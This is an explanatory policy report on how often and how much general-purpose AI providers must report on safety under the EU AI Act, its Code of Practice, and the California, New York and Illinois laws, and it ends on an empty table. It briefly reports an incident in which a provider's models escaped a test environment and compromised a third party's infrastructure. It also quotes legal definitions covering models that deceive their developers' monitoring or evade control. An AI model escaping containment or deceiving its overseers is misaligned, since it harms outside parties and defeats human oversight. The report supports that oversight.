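# Safety reporting by general-purpose AI providers: how often, how much, and whether it helps

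## What do general-purpose AI providers report, and why?

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. Chatbots run on such models, and a bank may answer its customers with the same model that a student uses to write code. The provider (called the "developer" in US state laws) is the company that develops the model and places it on the market. Providers write a great deal about the safety of their models. They send some of it to regulators and some to customers who build on the model, and they publish some on their websites. Since 2025 the European Union and California have legally required much of this reporting, and people now disagree about how often providers should report and how much.

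In the EU, the duties come from the AI Act, the bloc's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality", which is hard to measure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* therefore gives a rough test, which a model meets if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic). Safety reporting duties are heavier for models with what EU law calls systemic risk, a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Regulators presume a model carries this risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the first threshold, though the provider can contest the label.

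The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). Many large providers follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary tool for complying with the Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the signatories of its safety chapter (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). Meta declined to sign and has to show compliance in some other way. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of that chapter expected its rules to cover only 5 to 15 providers, according to their opening statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

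Reporting matters because a provider knows things about its model that nobody can learn by using it. Its staff chose the training data, have tested versions without safeguards, may be able to read reasoning text that users never see, and know roughly what the next model will do. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, call this an information deficit between industry and government, and point out that aviation regulators can inspect new aircraft technology and financial regulators get privileged access to new products. Martino Lena adds that, beyond holding test results, providers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and she says no rule compels them to disclose these as decisions. Her claim is a little too strong for companies that signed the Code, which must justify to the AI Office why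 they consider a model's risks acceptable, although they still choose the criteria.

### Five kinds of document

The Framework is a provider's standing document on how it assesses and limits severe risks across its models. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, both listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). A Framework that follows the Code sets out levels of capability at which a risk becomes more serious, the protections needed at each level, when the provider expects its models to reach each level, and who in the company is responsible. For example, a provider might commit not to release a model that can give real help to someone building a biological weapon unless specific safeguards are in place. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample Framework for an imaginary developer,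 *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025).

A Model Report applies that method to a particular model before release. Its core is the provider's argument that the risks are acceptable, including the conditions under which that argument would no longer hold. If a new model were much better than the last one at finding flaws in software, for example, the report would give its scores on hacking tests, describe the safeguards and explain why the provider thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. Providers who follow the Code also attach at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that AI Office staff can judge the results themselves. The system cards that many companies publish with new models are similar but public.

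Technical documentation mostly stays in the provider's files. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider must keep an up-to-date record of how it trained and tested the model and give it to the AI Office on request. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises the standard form, which covers the model's size, the sources of its training data and the energy used to train it, among other things. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers prepare separate documentation for customers. For example, a firm that wants to build a medical-records assistant on another company's model needs to know what inputs the model accepts and where it is unreliable.

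Some reports periodically update earlier information. Kodama and Chen explain that in California, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Signatories of the Code update the Model Reports on their most capable models about twice a year.

Providers write incident reports in response to specific events. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to the AI Office (Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*). Under the Code, an incident report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and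 the provider's response. The provider adds an analysis of the root cause later.

Each document has its own readers:

| Document | Regulator | Customers who build on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | AI Office, without redactions | Published version | Summary under the Code, where needed to assess or limit systemic risk; Californian law requires large developers to publish theirs |
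| Model Report | AI Office | Published summary | Summary, on the same condition |
| Technical documentation | AI Office, on request | A separate set written for them | Only a summary of the training data |
| Periodic update | AI Office; California's Office of Emergency Services | Published summary of an updated Model Report | The same summary |
| Incident report | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities; California's Office of Emergency Services | No copy under the Code | No copy under the Code |

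### What the reports are for

Kolt and colleagues say the goals of reporting are to make people aware of risks, improve practice inside the industry, and let policymakers see what is going on. In practice, these goals break down into more specific uses that call for different timing.

The most urgent reports are warnings. If a provider tells the government that a model has new biological or cyber capabilities, national security experts can propose further tests or controls before anyone exploits those capabilities. A warning that arrives three months late may be useless. Officials also use reports to check whether a company did what it promised. This work is slower, and complete records matter more than quick ones. In California, a large developer that violates its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

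Reports can also help a provider fix its own safeguards by showing how a rival's failed. Companies are reluctant to share such information with competitors, so Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers that contribute information receive any, and that details of how they build their models go only to governments. Incident reports under the Code go to authorities and not to other providers, so other providers can learn from them only through the authorities. Over the longer term, reports can also inform legislators. Early drafts of the AI Act did not deal with general-purpose models at all, which Kolt and colleagues take as a sign of how badly informed lawmakers were.

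The last use does not depend on an outside reader. A provider that has to write down the conditions under which its safety argument would fail must first work out what they are. In the yearly review of its Framework, it must also look for occasions on which it departed from its own rules. The introductory recitals of the *Safety & Security Chapter* note that information about an incident may be scattered or overwritten by the time a provider learns of it, so staff have to keep records beforehand.

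*Responsible Reporting* is a proposal that makes a case for reporting but does not measure its effects. It argues largely from other industries, and some of its authors worked at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would do the reporting. It also acknowledges that some developers may test less rigorously if the law obliges them to disclose the results of safety tests.

### Frequency, length, duplication and threshold

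People who say that providers report too much or too little may be talking about frequency, length, duplication, or the reporting threshold. Frequency is how often a report is due, and length is how much it contains. A report is a duplicate if the authority receiving it already has all the information in it or could get it from another authority. The reporting threshold is the legal test for whether a provider must report an event at all.

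The length, number and deadlines of reports can change independently. A provider could send one page every week or four hundred pages every two years. Halving the length of a Model Report would not change its due date. If lawmakers extended incident reporting to near misses (events that could have become serious incidents but did not), providers would file more reports under the same deadlines. Two reports on the same event are not duplicates if the authorities receiving them cannot share them with each other.

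The Code already has separate provisions to limit length and repetition. The level of detail should be proportionate to the risk, and a provider may refer to earlier filings instead of repeating them. It may also cover several models in one Model Report when their risk assessments depend on each other.

The main problem in 2026 has been the threshold for reporting an incident. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code's reporting schedule also covers serious cybersecurity breaches. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew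 of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which broke the story, notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an event has to be. Herbosch argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) goes further, saying that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts. Shorter forms or longer intervals between reports would not solve this problem.

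Disclosures also do not always contain what the regulator needs. In October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents over the summer because it found that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, adds that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to those incidents.

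How often providers report also depends on what makes a report due. A calendar-based report is due at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has changed. A trigger-based report is due after an event such as a release, a material change to the model or an incident. Many duties mix the two. Signatories of the Code review their Framework every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. They can skip the half-yearly update of a Model Report if the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed.

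Requiring reports only after certain events means fewer reports, but it relies on the provider to notice the event and judge that it matters. When no report arrives, the regulator cannot tell whether nothing happened or nobody looked. Under a fixed schedule, the provider has to check by a known date, though some reports will contain nothing new. Kolt and colleagues left open whether disclosure should come a set number of days before or after release, or when a model crosses some threshold of capability or risk, which is harder to define. They also left open whether governments should receive reports on a different schedule from other developers.

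### Two views of frequent reporting

Supporters of frequent reports argue that models change quickly, even after release. A provider can train a model further, connect it to new tools or give it more computing power for each answer without changing its name, and any of these can alter what the model can do. A report from the spring may describe a model quite different from the one people are using in the autumn. Signatories of the Code accept that they should assess risk continuously, so supporters find it odd for the regulator to hear from them only at release. The AI Office would also struggle to keep up without help. In July 2025 the chairs who oversaw the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* wrote that nobody at the Office had the job of following frontier developments and working out what they meant for its work. Regular reports supply some of that knowledge, and a fixed date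 makes it harder for a company to delay reporting bad news.

Critics' first concern is the time it takes to write and read the reports. The staff who can explain an evaluation to a regulator are often the ones who ran it, so reporting takes them away from testing models and building safeguards. Kolt and colleagues, who favour reporting, acknowledge that developers may lack the resources to collect and document the information and that recipients may lack the capacity to analyse it. The Code's chairs described the AI Office's staff as excellent but few and always working to urgent deadlines, and called for 100 people in its AI safety unit. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. If each model came with a regular report, officials could easily miss the one that contained a real warning. Critics who reason this way need not want less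 disclosure overall. Many of their objections would no longer apply if providers reported to the regulator promptly when something changed, and only then.

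## How does the European Union set the timing and length of reports?

The AI Act sets very few dates for safety reports. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation up to date. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks, and to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Neither article gives a deadline in days or guidance on report length. Article 56 leaves these details to codes of practice. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that such codes turn the duties in Articles 53 and 55 into working rules. Article 56 also calls for signatories to report regularly on how they apply the Code and on the results, but it does not define "regularly".

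The actual dates come from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, which the Commission published in July 2025. Nine independent experts wrote it, including Samwald and Bengio. Another of the nine, Markus Anderljung, also co-wrote the 2024 reporting proposal by Kolt and colleagues.

Only companies that sign the Code promise to meet its deadlines. A provider of a model with systemic risk that has not signed, such as Meta, must still report incidents without undue delay, but it has no fixed number of days and would have to convince the AI Office that the time it took was reasonable. Even for companies that sign, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The AI Office can enforce the rules only from 2027 for models that were already on the market when the rules took effect in August 2025, according to *EU General-Purpose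 AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) by the technology-law society SCL.

### The Framework: reviewed every year

After notifying the Commission that a model meets the criteria for systemic risk, a provider has four weeks to approve a Framework through its own governance process. It must also do so at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. The same deadline applies to every later update, which must come with a changelog explaining what changed and why.

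Once a model is on the market, the provider reviews its Framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the Framework or the provider's adherence to it. A planned change in how the provider trains its models could be grounds for an early review. A serious incident at a rival with a similar model could also be grounds, if it suggests that the provider's own risks are no longer acceptable. Reviewers assess whether the Framework suits the models the provider expects to build over the next 12 months, and look at any times staff departed from it.

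Two features of this timetable favour the provider. The five-day deadline runs from internal approval, so a company can take two months to approve a revision without missing it, although it must also make updates "without undue delay" after a review. The Code also does not separately require providers to send the AI Office the review itself, so if reviewers decide that the Framework needs no changes, the AI Office may receive nothing that year unless it asks.

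### The Model Report: due at release

Providers must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time they place the model on the market. They do not have to wait for a reply before releasing the model.

A provider can send the full report late, up to 15 business days (three weeks) after the model's release, if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith and if it files an interim report without delay. The interim report has to contain the provider's detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that argument would fail, how the company decided to go ahead, and any developments that change the wider risk landscape. It need not contain the test results, the sample outputs or the reports of outside evaluators, so officials could have the provider's conclusions without most of the evidence for up to three weeks while the public is already using the model.

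### Updates after release

The most intricate timing rules are in Measure 7.6, which covers updates to Model Reports. It combines a trigger with a calendar.

The trigger applies to every model with systemic risk. A provider must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its argument that the risks are acceptable. Samwald and colleagues give several examples:

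- One of the failure conditions in the original report has come true.
- The model's capabilities, its behavioural tendencies, or its access to tools and computing power have changed materially or will do so.
- People are using the model in materially different ways, or companies are building it into different products.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New research has shown that the original tests were unreliable, or has produced much better ones.

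How soon the provider must update the report depends on the cause. If the provider deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. For example, a company that wants to let its model run programs on users' computers may first have to redo part of its safety case. If the cause is external, such as a new test that exposes hidden capabilities, the provider has "a reasonable amount of time", with no fixed deadline. In both cases, the AI Office must receive the update within five business days of its approval, and the 15-day extension is also available.

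The calendar applies only to models that are among the provider's most capable on the market. For these, the AI Office should get an updated report at least every six months. A provider can skip the six-monthly update if any of the following is true:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools and computing power have not changed since the last report.
- The provider will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
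- For every systemic risk that the provider has identified, the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a model whose risks the provider may treat as acceptable.

For each six-monthly update, the provider has to carry out a full risk assessment, from identifying risks to deciding whether they are acceptable, although it may reuse any parts that are still valid. The Code suggests that evaluation teams need at least 20 business days for most risks and test methods, so a provider that left the work until the sixth month would spend most of that month on it.

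### When the six-monthly update falls due

Suppose a provider releases a new flagship model every two months, starting on 1 January, each more capable than the last. When the January model reaches its six-month date on 1 July, three stronger models are already on sale. The January model is probably no longer among the provider's most capable models, though the Code does not specify how many models that phrase covers. If the AI Office read the phrase broadly and the January model had changed since its release, the provider would have to update its report. In practice, the six-month date rarely matters for this provider, because the AI Office already receives six Model Reports a year, one with each release, and each describes how the new model differs from earlier ones.

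The result changes if the releases every two months are small, cheap models, so that in July the January flagship is still the provider's most capable model and no successor is due within a month. The company must then provide an update if it has changed the flagship's capabilities or connected it to new tools since January.

A provider might keep one flagship model for a year and change it every two weeks, by training it a little further, adding a tool, or allowing it more computing time for each answer. If staff correctly judge each change too small to undermine the safety argument, no trigger-based update falls due. Yet by July, after about a dozen changes, the model may be considerably more capable than the one in the January report. The six-monthly rule deals with this problem because any change in capabilities, tendencies or access, however small, disqualifies the provider from the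 exemption for unchanged models.

The provider may still be able to avoid this by arguing that the July version is "similarly safe or safer" compared with the January version, whose risks it has already assessed. It would have to run benchmarks and show no material increase in any identified risk, but the AI Office might not receive the results in an updated report.

The exemption for a provider about to release a more capable model depends on the expected release date, which can slip. The Code does not specify what happens if the new model is late. The sensible reading is that the update becomes due again, because the provider will no longer be placing a more capable model on the market in less than a month.

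### Incident deadlines

For serious incidents the Code replaces "without undue delay" with four deadlines, which vary with the harm:

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
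| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

These appear to be calendar days, since the Code refers to "business days" elsewhere. They run from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the harm. If a person dies in March and the company first connects the death to its chatbot in September, the ten days start in September. The provider must report once it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model led to the harm, directly or indirectly, even without proof. The deadlines also allow for unspecified "exceptional circumstances".

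Providers have five times as long to report a death as they do to report a failure of infrastructure. An earlier draft of the Code may explain why. In that draft, undue delay depended on how serious the incident was, whether it was still going on, and whether the AI Office or anyone else could respond. Other organisations can often still protect themselves from a cyberattack that is under way, so an early report may be more useful than a complete one.

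The provider sends an intermediate report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Resolving an incident means taking steps to repair the harm where possible and to deal with the underlying risk. Suppose a provider learns on 1 March that criminals used its model to break into a hospital's network, and files its first report on 6 March. Intermediate reports are due by 3 April and 1 May. If the provider resolves the incident on 10 May, the final report is due by 9 July. It would then have filed four reports in a little over four months.

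The first report can be incomplete if the company records what it does not yet know. Later reports add the root cause and any patterns in monitoring data, such as data on near misses, that seem connected to the incident.

An incident can also trigger the other reporting duties. If the break-in undermines the argument in the Model Report, the provider has to update the report and may have to review its Framework early.

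### Why Model Reports are long

The Code has no page limit or minimum length for a Model Report. Length depends on the contents that Samwald and colleagues prescribe:

- A description of the model, how the company trained it, its different versions, how people use it, and the principles and standing instructions that are meant to govern its behaviour.
- The argument for release, including the safety margins, the conditions under which the argument would fail, and how the company reached its decision.
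- The risk assessment, with estimates of each systemic risk, a comparison of the model with and without safeguards, and all relevant test results. The provider must also explain how it ran and scored each test and how hard it tried to bring out the model's full abilities.
- The safeguards and their limitations, the kinds of attacker that the company's security is meant to stop, and plans for developing the model over the next six months.
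- Any available reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers, or an explanation of why no outside evaluator took part.
- Developments that could change the risks from AI more widely, such as a training method that makes a model's written reasoning harder for people to follow.

The assessment probably takes up the most space, because it grows with the number of risks and tests. Every provider has to consider at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If a company ran ten evaluations for each risk, it would have 40 sets of results to explain and, at five random samples of inputs and outputs per evaluation, at least 200 samples to attach. A single sample from a test of an AI agent can be a long log of actions, and the AI Office can then ask for more samples.

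The development plans in a report also go out of date, because they cover only six months. After that, the AI Office can't tell from the report what the provider intends to do next unless the provider has updated it.

### Limits on repetition and detail

Several rules limit the length of reports. A provider can match detail to risk and refer to earlier filings, and it does not have to repeat an assessment that is still appropriate. It can combine several models in one Model Report only if its work on one cannot be understood without reference to the others. A flagship and two smaller models derived from it might qualify, but two unrelated models would not.

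If several similar serious incidents happen within the reporting period, the provider may include them in its reports on the first, as long as it meets the first incident's deadlines. For example, a company whose model gave the same dangerous medical advice to several people in one week could report those cases together.

Small and medium-sized firms, and slightly larger companies, can write less detailed Model Reports, but only as far as their size requires. They may also be exempt from some reporting commitments. Training models with systemic risk takes so much computing power that few of these firms are likely to do it, so these exceptions probably affect a small share of reports.

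The "similarly safe or safer" rule could matter more. To use it, a provider first needs a safe reference model. That can be a model that was on the market before July 2025, or one that has been through the full risk assessment and whose Model Report the AI Office has received. The provider must know the reference model well, which the Code assumes for the company's own models, and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. It then has to show three things about the new model:

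- It opens up no materially different way of causing the harm in question.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- It has no known difference in design, abilities or safeguards that the provider could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

A cheaper version of a flagship model might count as similarly safe or safer if it scores lower on biology and hacking tests and has the same safeguards. The provider could then release it without using outside evaluators, giving outsiders free access for testing afterwards, or publishing a summary of the report. If the model met the standard for every identified risk, the provider wouldn't have to make the six-monthly updates either. It would still have to give the AI Office a Model Report justifying the comparison.

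Comparing a new model with a reference model is a reasonable way to avoid assessing near-identical models repeatedly, but the rule is generous because a model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment. This will rarely help providers with their latest flagships, which are much more capable than the models of early 2025. It might help with a small model released in 2026 that only matches the flagships of that period. The Code is also unclear about whether a model that qualified by comparison can itself become the reference for the next one. If it can, a series of small increases in capability might add up to a large one without an outside evaluator seeing it. If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

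### How the drafts changed

The Code's authors published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which came out on 19 December 2024, explained many of their changes in notes, so it is possible to see some of what respondents wanted. The final version differs from that draft in several ways:

| Subject | Second draft | Final Code |
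|---|---|---|
| Review of the Framework | At least every six months, with the result sent to the AI Office | Every 12 months, or sooner if something undermines it; no separate duty to send the result |
| Reassessing a model on the market | At least every six months | After a material change; every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| First incident report | Without undue delay | Within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
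| Near misses | Reporting encouraged | Reported as part of the pattern behind a serious incident |
| Incident already reported under another law | Provider may send the same report | No such provision |
| Incident records | Kept for at least 12 months | Kept for at least five years |
| Publication | Framework, plus Model Reports or similar documents | Summaries, where needed to assess or limit systemic risk |

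Routine reporting became less frequent, while the rules on incidents became stricter and more exact. The second draft proposed numerical targets, such as rerunning, every six months, all evaluations for the highest level of risk and half of those for lower levels. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and colleagues, 2025) dropped these targets and tightened the reporting commitments instead. The number of commitments for models with systemic risk fell from 19 in the second draft to 16 in the third and 10 in the final text, partly because some were merged.

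Two large providers, Microsoft and Google, had objected to the six-monthly cycle in papers they sent to German ministries in February 2025, according to the German Bundestag's lobby register (2025). Microsoft argued in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* that reporting on Framework reviews every six months would divert safety engineers to "producing redundant documentation". It wanted updates only after major changes in a model's risk profile. Google complained in its *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* that writing reports every six months would keep essential staff away from core business. Framework reviews became yearly, but the six-monthly update remained for the most capable models.

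The third draft required providers to report on whether their Framework was adequate for each model four weeks after notifying the Commission of it, according to *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper. The report had to include forecasts of the model's capabilities and plans for dealing with its risks. The paper objected that most providers would still be training the model at that point and would have little reliable evidence to report. This is a strong argument against that deadline, though early forecasts could still have given the AI Office time to prepare. The final Code requires only an approved Framework at that stage. The paper also opposed compulsory reports on near misses, and the final Code does not require separate reports on them.

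Providers' concerns had already shaped the second draft. The first draft required Model Reports to match the documents a company used internally to make its decisions. Some respondents warned that this might lead legal departments to demand strict approval before staff could research systemic risks, and the second draft dropped the requirement. Providers also feared that sending a report before release would become a system of prior approval, so the second draft clarified that the report was due only at release. When providers objected that publishing Model Reports was too burdensome, the draft allowed them to redact more and publish system cards instead.

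The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil-society group, counted 30 uses of "are encouraged" in the second draft and called instead for firm requirements and public risk assessments. It later said that the third draft had moved further from the Act's spirit of transparency. Under the final Code, the public gets only summaries, and only under certain conditions. The German digital industry association Bitkom (2025) welcomed the final text as simpler than the early drafts but still wanted much less bureaucracy.

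Under the second draft of the Code, a provider that had already reported an incident under another framework, such as the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity law, could send the AI Office the same report. The incident rules in the final Code have no equivalent. This useful way to avoid duplicate reports disappeared just as the Code introduced short deadlines, which leave staff less time to prepare several versions.

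### The Model Documentation Form

The Code's transparency chapter has its own standard document, the Model Documentation Form. It applies to general-purpose models, including those without systemic risk, although many open-source models are exempt. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* added the form to its transparency section so that providers could record the necessary information in one place. ACT (2024), a trade group for app developers, had asked for ready-made templates in its response to the first draft.

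The form has no regular filing date because the AI Office gets the information only on request. Most of the dispute was about how precise the entries should be. The industry paper on the third draft objected to giving the amount of training data to two significant figures and proposed ranges instead. It also proposed leaving out the computing power needed to run a finished model, on the grounds that the Act covers only the power used to develop it. Ranges would protect trade secrets better, but they would make it harder to see how a model had grown from one version to the next.

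### Guidance in 2026

The AI Office also discusses the Code's meaning with the companies that signed it, in a body called the Signatory Taskforce. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, officials explained how providers can study the way people use a model after release and use the results in their risk assessments, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). This monitoring affects the timing of updates, because a provider without it is unlikely to notice that its safety argument has failed and that it owes an update.

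The meeting also covered clauses in some Frameworks that let a provider go ahead with a more capable model because competitors are deploying potentially unsafe ones. The AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

Changing the Code's dates is easier than changing the Act, because the AI Office can encourage updates without new legislation, although signatories would have to agree to them. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs who led the drafting recommended reviewing the safety chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency changes only in very rare cases. A two-year cycle would put the first review in mid-2027. European technical standards may eventually replace the Code, which its third draft described as a possible interim measure until such standards exist.

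## How much do other laws duplicate the European reports?

Three American states have the closest equivalents to the European duties. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The reports these laws require overlap a good deal with each other but much less with the European reports, mainly because the states set a far higher threshold for reporting an incident.

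### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the statute's text in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so some models fall under the European duties only. Most of the Californian duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue (including affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

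Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework on its website, follow it and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The required topics are close to those in the Code and include capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside evaluators and the security of model weights. The Code also covers when the provider expects its models to reach each level of capability, which SB 53 does not. One document could satisfy both sets of rules. The main difference is that the AI Office gets an unredacted copy, while Californian officials see the public version, from which the developer may cut trade secrets and security details.

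A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Smaller developers have to include only basic facts, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They can put all of this in a system card. Each developer defines in its own framework what counts as a substantial change, so two companies could make the same change and only one would have to publish a report.

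The AI Office learns far more from a Model Report than anyone can from these summaries. But California requires a published summary with every release, and the Code does not.

SB 53 also covers models that the public never sees. Developers often use a new model internally for months before release, for example to write code or run experiments. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use every three months, unless it specifies "another reasonable schedule" in writing. Kodama and Chen say the developer arranges this other schedule with the Office, but the statute does not require the Office to agree. A developer could probably report twice a year, to match the Code's updates. It is less clear whether a yearly summary would be reasonable.

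These summaries cover only the assessments a developer chooses to carry out, so a company can limit what the state learns by studying the risk less thoroughly. LawAI, a legal research group, points this out in proposals that accompany its paper *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The company's framework provides some check, because it must explain how the company assesses internal use and the company must follow it, but the company writes the framework itself.

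Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or another public safety agency, within 24 hours. The report to the Office needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. The developer may amend the report later but does not have to.

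Developers file incident reports and internal-use summaries through the portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, where the public can also report incidents. The developers' reports and summaries are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, Cal OES will give the governor and legislature a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about incidents.

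### What counts as a critical safety incident

Four kinds of event qualify under SB 53:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

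The second item depends on another definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

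- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information already publicly available in much the same form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm caused by a model together with other software if the model did not materially contribute.

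California's SB 53 sets a very different test from the EU's. If one person dies after following a chatbot's medical advice, a signatory of the Code must report the death within ten days. In California the death is not reportable unless it involved a loss of control or tampering with the weights, because one death is far short of a catastrophe. If a foreign government steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the Code requires a report within five days, but California does not require one. SB 53 does not cover breaches of fundamental rights.

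A few events must be reported only in California. A model that deceived its developer's monitoring system during ordinary work without harming anyone would probably not cause a serious incident under EU law. California would require a report if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, though LawAI doubts that any developer could judge this about its own model with confidence. Californian law also counts damage to intangible property, such as data, whereas "property" in the EU definition appears to mean physical objects.

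### What New York and Illinois add

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement California's SB 53, reports that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The wording is often identical. Both states use California's definition of a critical safety incident, its threshold of 10²⁶ training operations and its $500 million revenue test.

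New York's law gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, a fifth of the time California allows, according to the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The report goes to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also receives internal-use summaries every three months unless it agrees to a different schedule.

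A large developer must also file a disclosure statement with the office before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, but contains no safety information. The developer renews it every two years or when something material changes. Registration had opened by mid-November 2026, when the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

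The office can also write rules, and the Act lists further items it may consider asking for, including information after an incident and copies of frameworks. New York's reports could therefore become longer without a new law.

Illinois's governor signed the third law on 6 July 2026. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the disclosure statement requirement starts in January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements start in January 2028. The enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets no later start date for incident reports, release reports or internal-use summaries, so these appear to start in 2027 as well.

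The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has departed from the rules, and how well its internal controls work. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The audit covers the framework, release reports and internal-use summaries. A separate section of the Act covers incident reports, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer has reported every incident it should.

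| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
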